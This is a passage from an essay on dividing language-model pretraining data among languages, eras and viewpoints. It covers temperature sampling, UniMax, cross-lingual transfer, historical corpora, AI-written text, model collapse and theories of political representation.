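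A developer can also set a floor, a minimum amount of training for every language. This is the rule of coverage, and it suits a general-purpose model because a model needs a certain amount of text in a language before it is useful in that language. Speakers of the largest languages are worse off under this rule, though each loses little if the floor is low. Finding enough text is difficult. Fijian accounts for about 0.0001% of Common Crawl's pages, or some 2,000 pages in a monthly archive. If they average 1,000 tokens each, the developer would have to train the model on every page about fifty times to reach a floor of 100 million tokens, unless it could find more Fijian elsewhere.

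### Temperature sampling

Many developers compromise between available text and equal shares with a formula called *temperature sampling*. If language *g* has n<sub>g</sub> tokens of text, its share of the training is

n<sub>g</sub><sup>α</sup> / Σ n<sub>h</sub><sup>α</sup>,

where the sum runs over all the languages. When α is 1, each language gets its share of the available text. When α is 0, all get the same. (The "temperature" is 1/α.)

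Suppose the developer of the three-language corpus sets α to 0.3. The powers are

- A: 900<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 7.70
- B: 90<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 3.86
- C: 10<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 2.00

and they add up to about 13.55. Dividing each by the total gives shares of about 57, 28 and 15 percent. In a run of 1,000 billion tokens, the model would see 568 billion tokens of A, so more than a third of the A text would go unused. It would see 285 billion tokens of B, or just over three passes through the text, and 147 billion of C, or nearly 15 passes.

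*mT5* used this value of α. English had 46% of the pages in mC4 but got 5.7% of the training, while Javanese had 0.009% of the pages and got about 0.4%. For a later stage, the paper lowered α to 0.1, which it describes as nearly uniform.

They needed that later stage because dividing the pretraining data carefully had not been enough. After further training on only English questions and answers, the model sometimes slipped into English when answering questions in other languages, even in the middle of a Russian word. Some answers did not appear in the passage they were meant to come from, many because the model had accidentally translated them. The developers mixed multilingual text back in at a ratio of only 1 to 100, which cut the rate of such answers by more than 70% in the two smallest models.

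Temperature sampling does not account for the number of speakers. Tamil and Basque have equal shares of Common Crawl's pages, so applying the formula to those pages would give the two languages equal shares of the training data for every value of α. A developer who chooses a low α out of concern for people in neglected language communities will help 750,000 Basque speakers as much as 85 million Tamil speakers.

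### What repeated text is worth

The model can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from its first pass through a text. By the tenth pass, it already predicts much of the text correctly, so it has little error left to learn from, and it increasingly memorises particular sentences.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of how multilingual models improve with size and data, put this into a formula. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and the model sees D tokens in all, with D larger than U, the training is worth as much as

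U × [1 + (1 − e<sup>−λ(D/U − 1)</sup>) / λ]

tokens of new text. The constant λ, which they estimate from experiments, determines how fast the value of repetition fades. However often the developer repeats the text, the total can never exceed U × (1 + 1/λ).

If λ were 0.2, a value invented for illustration, the second pass through C's 10 billion tokens would be worth about 9 billion new tokens, and the fourteenth less than 1 billion. All 147 billion tokens together would be worth about 57 billion new ones, and no amount of repetition could raise that above 60 billion.

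UniMax, which Google researchers published in 2023, divides training as equally as possible among languages while capping the number of passes over each language's text. The smallest language is allocated first and gets either an equal share or as much as the cap allows, whichever is less. The rest is then divided among the other languages in the same way. With a cap of four passes and 1,000 billion tokens of training, C gets 40 billion. An equal share of the remaining 960 billion would be 480 billion, but B has only 90 billion tokens of text, so the cap limits it to 360 billion. A gets the other 600 billion.

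| Rule | A | B | C | Passes through C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available text | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| UniMax, four passes at most | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4 |
| Temperature sampling, α = 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 14.7 |
| Speakers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

With λ at 0.2, four passes over C's text are equivalent to about 33 billion new tokens. Temperature sampling uses another 107 billion tokens of training on C, which add the equivalent of only 24 billion more. UniMax uses those 107 billion on A and B instead. This is more efficient, but B's share of the training then exceeds its share of speakers, while C's is only a fifth of its share of speakers. No choice of weights can make up for missing text, so a developer who wants to serve speakers of C has to collect more text in C.

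### How languages help and hinder each other

These calculations assume that the model learns each language separately. Longpre and colleagues used 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to test how far this is true.

To measure how much one language helps another, the researchers compared a model trained on a single language with one trained half on that language and half on a second. Suppose the Catalan model reaches a certain error after 42 billion tokens. If a model trained on equal parts Catalan and Spanish needs 84 billion tokens to match it, it has trained on the same amount of Catalan, so the Spanish has neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scores 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63)/42 = 0.5. A negative score means that the second language hurt. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the scores of the others.

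Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But most help depended on the two languages being closely similar. Pairs that shared a script averaged a score of −0.23, and other pairs −0.39. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the study. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return.

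This means that equal shares can have very unequal results. A model learns some of its Catalan from Spanish, so it can need less text in Catalan than in a language with no large relatives. To serve speakers of both equally well, a developer would have to give the more isolated language more than an equal share of the corpus, but it usually has less than an equal share of the text on the web. Van Oort and colleagues relied on the same effect when they added German and Danish to help their model learn Dutch.

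#### The price of adding languages

A model has limited capacity, so each added language may leave less room for the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues modelled the error on one language as

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + A × K<sup>φ</sup> / N<sup>a</sup> + B × K<sup>ψ</sup> / D<sup>b</sup>,

where K is the number of languages, N the size of the model and D the amount of text in that language. L<sub>∞</sub> is the error that would remain however large the model and its data were, and A, B, *a* and *b* are constants. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. The positive φ means that more languages need a larger model. The negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it learns something from the others.

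By one estimate, a developer who goes from 25 languages to 100 can keep the error on the original languages unchanged by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then has 32% less text than before. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, nearly matching the fourfold increase in languages.

Covering more languages is therefore expensive, but nobody has to accept a worse model if the developer pays for it. At a fixed budget, some speakers do get a worse model. English speakers probably lose most, since English gained less from other languages than they gained from English. The estimate assumes equal shares and ignores repetition, so it overstates how well languages with little text would do.

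For a general-purpose model, these results support giving a minimum amount of training to every language that has enough text to reach it in a few passes, and dividing the rest of the training by expected use. For languages with less text, the money would probably do more good spent on finding or commissioning more.

### What a language's share hides

A language's share of the tokens in a corpus depends on the *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers designed mainly for English break other scripts into many small pieces. *M-GATE* found that a character of Khmer took 2.2 times as many tokens as a character of English with Google's tokenizer, but the same Khmer text could take about six times as many tokens with some other companies' tokenizers. A developer could therefore multiply Khmer's share of tokens by changing the tokenizer, without adding any Khmer text.

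Some of the training text in a language may be produced by software. Van Oort and colleagues used a program to translate English and Spanish transcripts of YouTube videos into Dutch, and a language model to reword Dutch sentences built from a database of facts. They concede that the reworded text was not as good as human writing. Translations can teach a model Dutch words, but the people in the videos are still talking about life in English- and Spanish-speaking countries. *Common Corpus*, by contrast, reports using no machine-translated text.

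Text from chatbots has the opposite effect, raising the share of English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts AI-generated text at about a third of English-only pages and a sixth of pages without English in August 2026. Leaving those pages out would lower the share of English-only pages from 36% to about 32% and raise the share without English from 37% to about 40%.

#### Dialects and speech

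A single language label can also cover very different varieties. Aji and colleagues cite research in which more than half of Javanese vocabulary differed between cities. The word for "I" is *inyong* in the west of Java, *aku* in the centre and east, and *kulo* in the polite style that people use with their elders. A corpus could contain plenty of Javanese but almost none of the kind spoken in the west. Tests can miss this variation too. *M-GATE* covers only languages with a widely accepted written standard, which rules out Kurdish, and acknowledges that this favours languages backed by institutions.

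Persian has a good deal of text, including one corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. However, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* finds that medical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional usage are still scarce in Persian corpora, which news and blogs can dominate.

To get text in a language that is mainly spoken, a developer has to record and transcribe speech. *VAANI* (2026) describes a project that does this across India. The project had recorded 14,868 hours of Hindi and transcribed 957 of them. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts come to fewer than 9 million words, while mC4 already had 24 billion tokens of written Hindi. For Lepcha, a language of the eastern Himalayas, the project had under eight hours of recordings and no transcripts. A full transcript would be about the length of a short novel. Recordings are valuable for building speech software and for preserving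 a language, but at this rate they will not give mainly spoken languages nearly as much text in a pretraining corpus as written languages have.

#### Who wrote the text

The smaller a language's share of the corpus, the more easily one organisation can dominate the text in that language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* searched FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, for articles from state media, including editorially independent outlets as well as government-controlled ones. Such articles made up about 0.3% of the 197 million pages from an August 2020 crawl. That is some 600,000 pages, about as many as mC4 has in Javanese. State media that published as much in a language with a small share could supply a large part of a model's training text in that language.

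Religious organisations are another common source of text in small languages. Aji and colleagues list a collection of translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses as a source for dozens of Indonesia's local languages, and researchers have used the Bible to test translation into Javanese and Sundanese. Missionaries often produce the first substantial body of writing in a small language, so developers are glad to have it. But in such text outsiders are addressing a community, so a corpus made up of it shows very little of how the community's members talk to one another.

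### Communities that object

Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to Common Crawl's mailing list, that the archive "should be representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English for the addresses of websites that its crawler might have missed. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports 266 contributions from 67 people, with over 4,700 addresses in total. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is tiny for an archive of about two billion pages.

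Not every community wants its language included in training data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has refused to give its Māori-language recordings to technology companies, and licenses them only for purposes that benefit Māori. Its leaders object to outsiders taking the language and selling it back to Māori, and the history of Māori land offers a parallel. Meanwhile, mC4 already contained about 100 million tokens that software had labelled as Māori.

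Common Crawl writes that content in a language ultimately belongs to "their respective linguistic communities", but its procedures don't give those communities an owner's control. A site's owner can refuse the crawler with a robots.txt file, but a community has no similar way to refuse, and any speaker may suggest a site that belongs to someone else. Giving communities more control would be hard because it is often unclear who could refuse on their behalf. Some Māori writers may want their work in a corpus so that their children can use a chatbot in Māori, and honoring an elder's objection would make that harder.

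The objection is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks covering more languages is always better. On a list of languages that a corpus ought to contain, a language whose speakers have refused looks the same as one that nobody has collected yet, and a developer with a minimum to meet will try to add both. The developer could instead list separately the languages it left out for lack of text and those it left out because a recognised body of speakers asked it to. The corpus would cover fewer languages, but readers would know which gaps the developer should try to fill.

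## Dividing the corpus among eras

Two corpora with the same amount of Dutch can still differ greatly if one consists of last year's web pages and the other of books from the 1880s. After setting each language's share, a developer therefore also has to decide how old the text should be, or accept whatever ages the sources have.

### How old the text is

Text from the web is nearly all recent. Dodge and colleagues sampled a million web addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each one. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, the year Common Crawl collected them. The Internet Archive had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes finds a page many months after its creation. The method also dates the page rather than the words on it, so a copy of *Pride and Prejudice* posted in 2012 counts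 as text from 2012.

Newer corpora add later crawls but reach little further back. FineWeb's crawls run from 2013 to June 2025, according to *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), but a crawl also picks up older pages. *Dated Data* (2024) found that some of the text in a Common Crawl archive is much older than the archive. It also found several versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which remain because deduplication software often misses copies that differ slightly.

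Library collections hold older text than web corpora do. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens, which Google had scanned. Only about two thirds of the volumes in the slightly larger collection they came from could be dated. Of those, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920, and more than half between 1880 and 1910. These dates presumably refer to the printing, so an 1890 edition of Shakespeare would be dated 1890. The cultural part of *Common Corpus* also includes many books and periodicals from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It shares very little with the web corpora. A check of FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains found less than 2% of their pages in it.

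A developer could combine the two kinds of source, but the old text would remain a small part. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) estimate in *Introducing talkie* that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Adding a trillion to the 20.7 trillion used for JoyAI-LLM Flash would give a historical share of less than 5%.

### What survives of the past

By a common estimate, about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820. We know what a farm labourer thought of his landlord, if at all, mostly from people who could write, such as a court clerk or the landlord. What was written also had to survive. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) lists the later losses: much was never printed, much of what was printed is not digitised, and nobody has transcribed most of the digitised handwriting. The papyrologist Anna Dolganov, quoted in *AI Model for Ancient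 Papyri* on the language blog languagehat (2026), counts a million Greek papyri that no one has ever read.

Even a team that looks for variety ends up mostly with what libraries scanned in bulk. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They added parliamentary debates, pamphlets, dialogues and the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and pickpockets gave evidence. Books from Harvard's library still make up 97.7% of the corpus, and the Old Bailey proceedings make up 0.07%.

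Copyright leaves a gap between 1931 and the spread of the web in the 1990s, a period whose books and newspapers are mostly neither free to copy nor online. In the United States, works published in 1930 entered the public domain at the start of 2026. In the European Union, protection lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a 1930 novel whose author died in 1990 is free to copy in the United States but protected in the European Union until the end of 2060. A corpus built from web pages and free books contains a great deal about the end of the European empires, but mainly from people looking back on it. A developer can pay to license archives that fill this gap.

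Scanning does further damage because libraries turn page images into text with optical character recognition, which often misreads complicated layouts and dirty scans. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up rules raised the figure to 70%. The damage is probably greater for newspapers, which have narrow columns, than for books. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

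### What the age of text does to a model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this question in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on dated examples from five tasks, such as summarising news and guessing a politician's party from tweets, and tested it on examples from each year.

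Models did best when the pretraining text and the test came from about the same time. Each year of mismatch lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. That is roughly a seventh of the loss from a year's mismatch in the later, task-specific training, but the later training did not make up for it, even when its examples came from the same year as the test. Scores fell more steeply when the test text was newer than the pretraining corpus than when it was older. A much smaller model showed hardly any effect, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to the age of their data.

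Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated the test year by year. For three web corpora, they trained a separate small model on each year's crawls. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the second term accounts for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. The difference grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and again it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text. People always use a model after its developer has collected the corpus, so they always face the worse kind of mismatch. This is a good practical argument for recent text that doesn't depend on any view about whose opinions deserve weight.

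A developer may still have reason to train on text from before the latest year. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides 2.9 trillion tokens of web text into 114 dated parts, so that researchers can update a model month by month. Mixing older text into each update was important for keeping what the model had learned from the general web, though it mattered less for some specialised subjects.

Mixing text from different eras also affects which year a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this by having models complete sentences that began with a date and needed a past, present or future verb. The year a model treated as the present depended on the dates in its pretraining text. Old copies of Wikipedia articles can therefore make a model less up to date than its official cut-off suggests, as *Dated Data* found.

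### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers want a model trained on nothing recent. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and neither can a model trained on accounts of that war. Instructions don't reliably remove the knowledge. The three researchers' Ranke-4B models have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), they were trained on 80 billion tokens. That paper describes similar models for Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for Classical Chinese. Economists use later cut-offs so that a model asked to forecast a past year's markets hasn't been trained on the results.

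Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They wanted to know whether such a model could anticipate later events and inventions, and whether it could learn to write computer code from a few examples. So far it has managed only very short programs. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Models apparently learn these skills about as well from old books as from the web, so the choice of era matters most for facts and attitudes.

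To check that a cut-off works, researchers measure how surprising a model finds later events. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated

−log<sub>2</sub> P(description) / length in bytes,

where P is the probability the model gives to the description. For their own model and others like it, the figure rose for events after the cut-off, while for a modern model it stayed fairly flat. The barrier leaks, however. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, probably because misdated documents or modern introductions to old books had slipped into the corpus.

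#### Whose 1930?

Polay and colleagues, who study history and computer science, asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was no, and it included a defence of segregation. They object that a casual user may take this for what people in 1930 believed, although white, male and elite writers probably dominate the corpus. A Black schoolteacher in Chicago would have answered differently, and Black newspapers of the time printed such answers. When Polay and colleagues wrote, outsiders couldn't tell whether the corpus included those newspapers, because talkie's team had not released its list of sources.

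The 1930 date is misleading too, because talkie's training data mixes a century or more of print and only ends in that year. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the model sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, whose term ended in 1861. Its answers are decent evidence that somebody published a view, but poor evidence of how many people held it or when.

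Polay and colleagues also fault the team for doing so little to restrain offensive answers. This conflicts with the other half of their criticism, since a politer talkie would be a less accurate record of what was printed. *Common Corpus*, by contrast, used a classifier trained to filter harmful passages from its old books and newspapers, so that a modern model would not repeat them. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but removing racist books makes the nineteenth century look kinder than it was. A model that had read only the filtered version would struggle to explain what the abolitionists were arguing against.

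### The claims of the dead and the unborn

G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known argument for counting the dead. In *Orthodoxy* (1908), he defended tradition as giving votes to "the most obscure of all classes, our ancestors". He argued that democrats, who refuse to disqualify people by the accident of their birth, shouldn't disqualify them by the accident of their death. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If a developer applied Chesterton's argument literally and gave each of them an equal share of the corpus, the 8.3 billion now alive would get 7% of the text. Most of the others lived before printing, so the developer would have to fill their share with the writings of a few of them.

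Chesterton would not have accepted that substitute. He trusted legends because the sane majority of a village made them, and thought the village's books were usually the work of its one madman. A developer could answer him by giving extra weight to proverbs, songs and folk tales. But even with better records, a deeper problem would remain, because the dead cannot hear an argument and change their minds as voters can. A doctor who scoffed at hand-washing in 1850 might have given in after seeing the evidence for germs, but counting his opinion holds him to it forever. This seems to me a reason to keep the arguments past people made, which readers can still weigh, without giving each century a quota of opinions.

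If there is moral progress, and people learned that slavery is wrong much as they learned about germs, then newer text is a better guide and should get more weight instead. But a text's date doesn't show whether its views come from learning or fashion. In the 1920s eugenics was the modern view, and universities taught it. A developer of that time who preferred recent text would have given more weight to eugenics and less to older religious objections that now look wiser.

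ProgressGym, a project that Tianyi Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, provides text from nine centuries, beginning with the thirteenth, and models trained on each century's text. Researchers can use these to test whether a method keeps up with changing values or predicts the next change. The purpose is to stop AI systems from fixing today's moral blind spots in place. This is a strong argument for keeping old text with its dates attached, but a change in the text need not reflect a change in anyone's beliefs. In all three of the web corpora that Thomas and colleagues studied, the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its crawl. Over nine centuries, the people who write have changed from a small, largely clerical minority to most of the world's adults, so a method that extends trends in the text may be projecting the spread of literacy rather than a change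 in values.

People not yet born have written nothing, so someone else would have to represent them. A 2015 law gave Wales a commissioner for future generations, and a developer could similarly add text that argues for their interests, on climate or public debt for example. But living people wrote all of that text, and they disagree about what their descendants will want, so adding it gives extra weight to the views of some living people. The alternative is to leave room for correction by retraining models on what later generations write and keeping today's models from settling questions permanently. This helps only people born while correction is still possible.

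These arguments favor coverage, which means including enough dated text from each period to show what people thought and why, while training mostly on recent text because that is what users need. None of them supports matching each era's share of the corpus to its population.

### Text that AI wrote

Recent text also contains the most AI writing. The earlier estimate for August 2026, that AI generated about a third of English-only web pages, fits what Thomas and colleagues found in two training corpora. They used software to estimate the probability that AI wrote each document. The average was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry". Both are rough indicators of AI writing, since detectors make mistakes and people pick up phrases from what they read.

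Machine-made text is older than chatbots. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which uses software to translate foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the site's patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. Some older patents had first gone through scanning software, which added its own errors.

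#### Training on model output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation *model collapse*. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some custom, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none mentions the custom is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, in which case a model trained only on those documents could not learn of it.

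The experiment mostly replaced the old data at each step, which nobody does with the web. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the more realistic case, also in 2024, in which new text joins the old. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data multiplies the original error by *n* after *n* generations. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

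which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the multipliers are 10 and 1.55. Their experiments with small language models agreed. Collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the older human text. But a bound on the average error doesn't protect rare customs or opinions, whose share of the corpus still shrinks if AI-written pages seldom mention them.

#### Whether it counts as human writing

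AI-written pages belong in a corpus meant to represent the text people read, but most of them don't belong in one meant to show what people think. A page that a chatbot wrote for an advertiser mainly repeats earlier writers, altered to suit the preferences of whoever did the post-training, so including it counts the earlier writers again.

Many documents are partly human-written and partly AI-written. A letter that someone drafted and a chatbot tidied still expresses that person's view. A developer who dropped everything an AI detector flagged would lose such letters, along with some entirely human writing. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by people taking an exam in English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, though they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. Current detectors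 may be better, but errors like these would remove writing by people whose English is already scarce in the corpus.

A developer could avoid having to detect AI-written text by using nothing written after November 2022. The model would then fall further behind its users every year. Its training data would also include nothing by people who were too young to write online then, such as someone who was ten and is now fourteen.

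## Dividing the corpus among viewpoints

A corpus leaves out some adults as well as people who were too young to write in 2022. Most adults publish little or nothing, and a few publish a great deal. This is a problem for developers who want a corpus to reflect what people believe, because they can count documents but usually can't count the people who hold each view.

### Documents and believers

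Suppose that 600 of a town's 1,000 adults support closing the high street to cars and 400 oppose it. Over a year, 900 of the adults write nothing about it. Another 90 write one post each, with 54 for and 36 against, the same split as in the town. The last 10 write 100 posts each, and eight of these 10 people are against.

| | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 600 | 400 | 60% |
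| Authors | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Posts | 254 | 836 | 23% |

A corpus of every post would be exactly proportional to what the town wrote, and it would make the town look heavily opposed to the plan, as would a random sample of the posts. Counting each author once would bring the figure to 56%, but the developer would have to know who wrote each post. The developer would also have to assume that the 900 silent people think like the 90 who wrote once, which nobody can check from the posts.

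The same caution applies to counts of political text in real corpora. The training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined contained, on average, 3.16 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. This doesn't mean that left-wing people outnumber right-wing ones by three to one among authors, let alone in the population. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, so a few prolific organisations could shift the ratio considerably.

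### Resemblance and authority

Political theorists have long argued about whether representatives should resemble the people they represent. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in *Political Representation*. Pitkin distinguishes *descriptive* representation, in which representatives stand for people by being like them, from *substantive* representation, in which they act in people's interest. She separates both from the formal arrangements of *authorisation* and *accountability*. Authorisation, such as an election, gives someone the right to act for others, and accountability lets those others punish or remove a representative who fails them. A lawyer can represent a client without resembling them, and a parliament that matched the population in age, sex and income could still ignore everyone's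 wishes. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, and objected that the descriptive view left "no room for representation as accountability".

Chasalow and Levy point out that representative data represent a population by resembling it, and they give an example of what can be lost as a result. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to report on the local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These volunteers spoke for their neighbours and were supposed to have better judgment than them. When the reports proved inaccurate in the 1920s, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, and later chose the farmers at random. The sample now resembled the country's farmers, but farmers no longer had a lasting relationship with the department, which used the figures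 mainly to plan its own interventions.

People whose writing is in a training corpus are in a weaker position than those farmers, who could at least refuse to answer. If a corpus contains a million posts by nurses, the model may write convincingly about night shifts, but no nurse authorised it to speak for nurses, and nurses can't dismiss it. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, the philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes acting for others from portraying something *as* something. A corpus can portray nurses as heroic or as exhausted. Adding text by nurses may make the portrait more accurate, but it doesn't give them any power over how a company uses that portrait.

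#### Reasons to value resemblance

Anne Phillips gave four arguments for descriptive representation: members of disadvantaged groups gain confidence from seeing people like themselves in office; the presence of these representatives partly makes up for past injustice; they raise interests that others overlook; and a more diverse set of representatives encourages people to take part in politics and strengthens democratic institutions. Jane Mansbridge considers resemblance valuable only when a group distrusts outsiders, when nobody has yet worked out what the group's interests are, when people have doubted that its members are fit to rule, or when past discrimination has damaged the government's legitimacy.

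The argument about overlooked interests applies almost unchanged to a corpus. Wheelchair users write about broken lifts and cobbled streets, and few other people do. A model trained without their text would probably plan a day out in Prague without mentioning either. Mansbridge's point about interests that nobody has worked out applies only in part. A legislator from a group can respond to a new bill, while a corpus contains only what the group's members have already written. A model may extrapolate from that text, but nobody from the group is there to correct it.

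Most of the other arguments depend on a person holding office. Readers can't take inspiration from an author whose words have been absorbed into a model's parameters. A group that distrusts outsiders may find a model easier to talk to if it handles their way of speaking well, but they still have to decide whether to trust the company that runs it. Past injustice could justify paying a community for its text or letting it set terms for the text's use, but it is a poor reason for taking the text without asking, as the Māori broadcaster's objection showed. The argument from legitimacy could do harm, since a company that called its model legitimate because everyone's text was in it would be claiming consent that nobody gave.

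John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose an approach that suits text better. Because bodies such as the World Trade Organization affect too many people to include them all, they suggest that such bodies represent *discourses*, meaning shared sets of concepts and assumptions, instead of individuals. A developer who followed this approach would try to include a good statement of every significant way of thinking about a subject, however many people held it. This form of coverage requires a list of discourses but no count of the people who hold them. Iris Marion Young warns that a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones, and a corpus with a single category for "the Latino view" could do the same.

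### Settled facts, open questions and values

People who want viewpoints represented proportionally often have elections in mind, but many disagreements are about questions it makes little sense to vote on.

Some disagreements concern settled facts. If 15% of a country's adults believed that vaccines cause autism, 15% of the text on the subject in a proportional corpus would support that belief. The corpus would be closer to public opinion, but the model would be less reliable, because the number of believers doesn't affect what vaccines do. Giving each side half the text would be worse. This is *false balance*, the mistake a broadcaster makes by inviting one climate scientist and one denier. Removing every false claim would also cause a problem, because a model trained without any mention of the autism claim can't answer a worried parent well.

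*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, uses a standard that requires a neutral article to present all significant viewpoints proportionally and avoid exaggerating fringe views. If a view is common among the public but rare among researchers, an article can't do both unless its editors decide whose opinions to count.

Other disagreements are about facts that nobody has yet established, such as how many jobs a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. The division of opinion among researchers is some evidence of the answer, but the division of text is much weaker evidence, because a hundred news articles may report the same study. Minorities are also sometimes right. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before accepting it in the 1960s. Training data needs to include the main explanations and the evidence for each, because the share of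 text that supports an explanation is a poor measure of how strong its evidence is.

The case for proportionality is strongest in disputes about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, because there are no experts whom everyone accepts and democracies settle such disputes by counting each person's view equally. But a moral view can be common and still be wrong. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. Unless morality is whatever a society accepts at the time, one of those majorities was wrong. A model that matched public opinion in 1958 would usually have advised interracial couples not to marry.

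A defender of proportionality can reply that if the shares don't follow the population, they will follow the developer's opinions, which have even less authority. This seems a sound objection to a developer tilting a corpus towards its own side. It is a weaker objection to coverage, which requires the developer to decide which views deserve a proper statement but not how much weight each should get.

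Many disputes combine different kinds of questions. Whether to close a country's nuclear plants depends on how many people past accidents killed, what new plants will cost, and how much the living owe to people who will inherit the waste. No single division of the training text between supporters and opponents would suit all three questions.

### Knowing a view without holding it

A common reply to worries about balance is that a model should *know* every view and need not endorse any. A historian can explain why people joined the Nazi party without wanting to join it. To train such a model, the developer needs enough text by people who hold each view for the model to state it as they would. Beyond that point, more text supporting the view adds little. The reply therefore supports covering every view much more than it supports representing views proportionally.

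Models handle some views better than others. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment in which chatbots translated speeches from the European Parliament. The translations were better for speakers from the traditional parties of left and right than for those from the radical left, the far right or the greens. An auditor who compared only left with right could have missed this difference.

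A model may also learn a caricature of a view. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model how someone from Russia would answer a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In the survey itself, about 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable, the same share as in the United States, and 42.1% had called it acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. The researchers suggest that the model had too little text from Russia and had learned superficial associations. A developer could get this result even with plenty of text *about* Russians, which is easy to find in English.

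However, text that teaches a model about a viewpoint can also shift the model's own answers towards it, as more text from one side did in the experiments with partisan news and state media. A developer who relies only on covering each viewpoint therefore has to check which way the finished model leans.

### The opinions models express

Researchers have been comparing models' opinions with people's since at least 2022, mostly using questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public. Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Their model, which Anthropic had trained mostly on English text, gave answers most like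 those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even when it was asked in Russian, its answers were not most like those of Russians.

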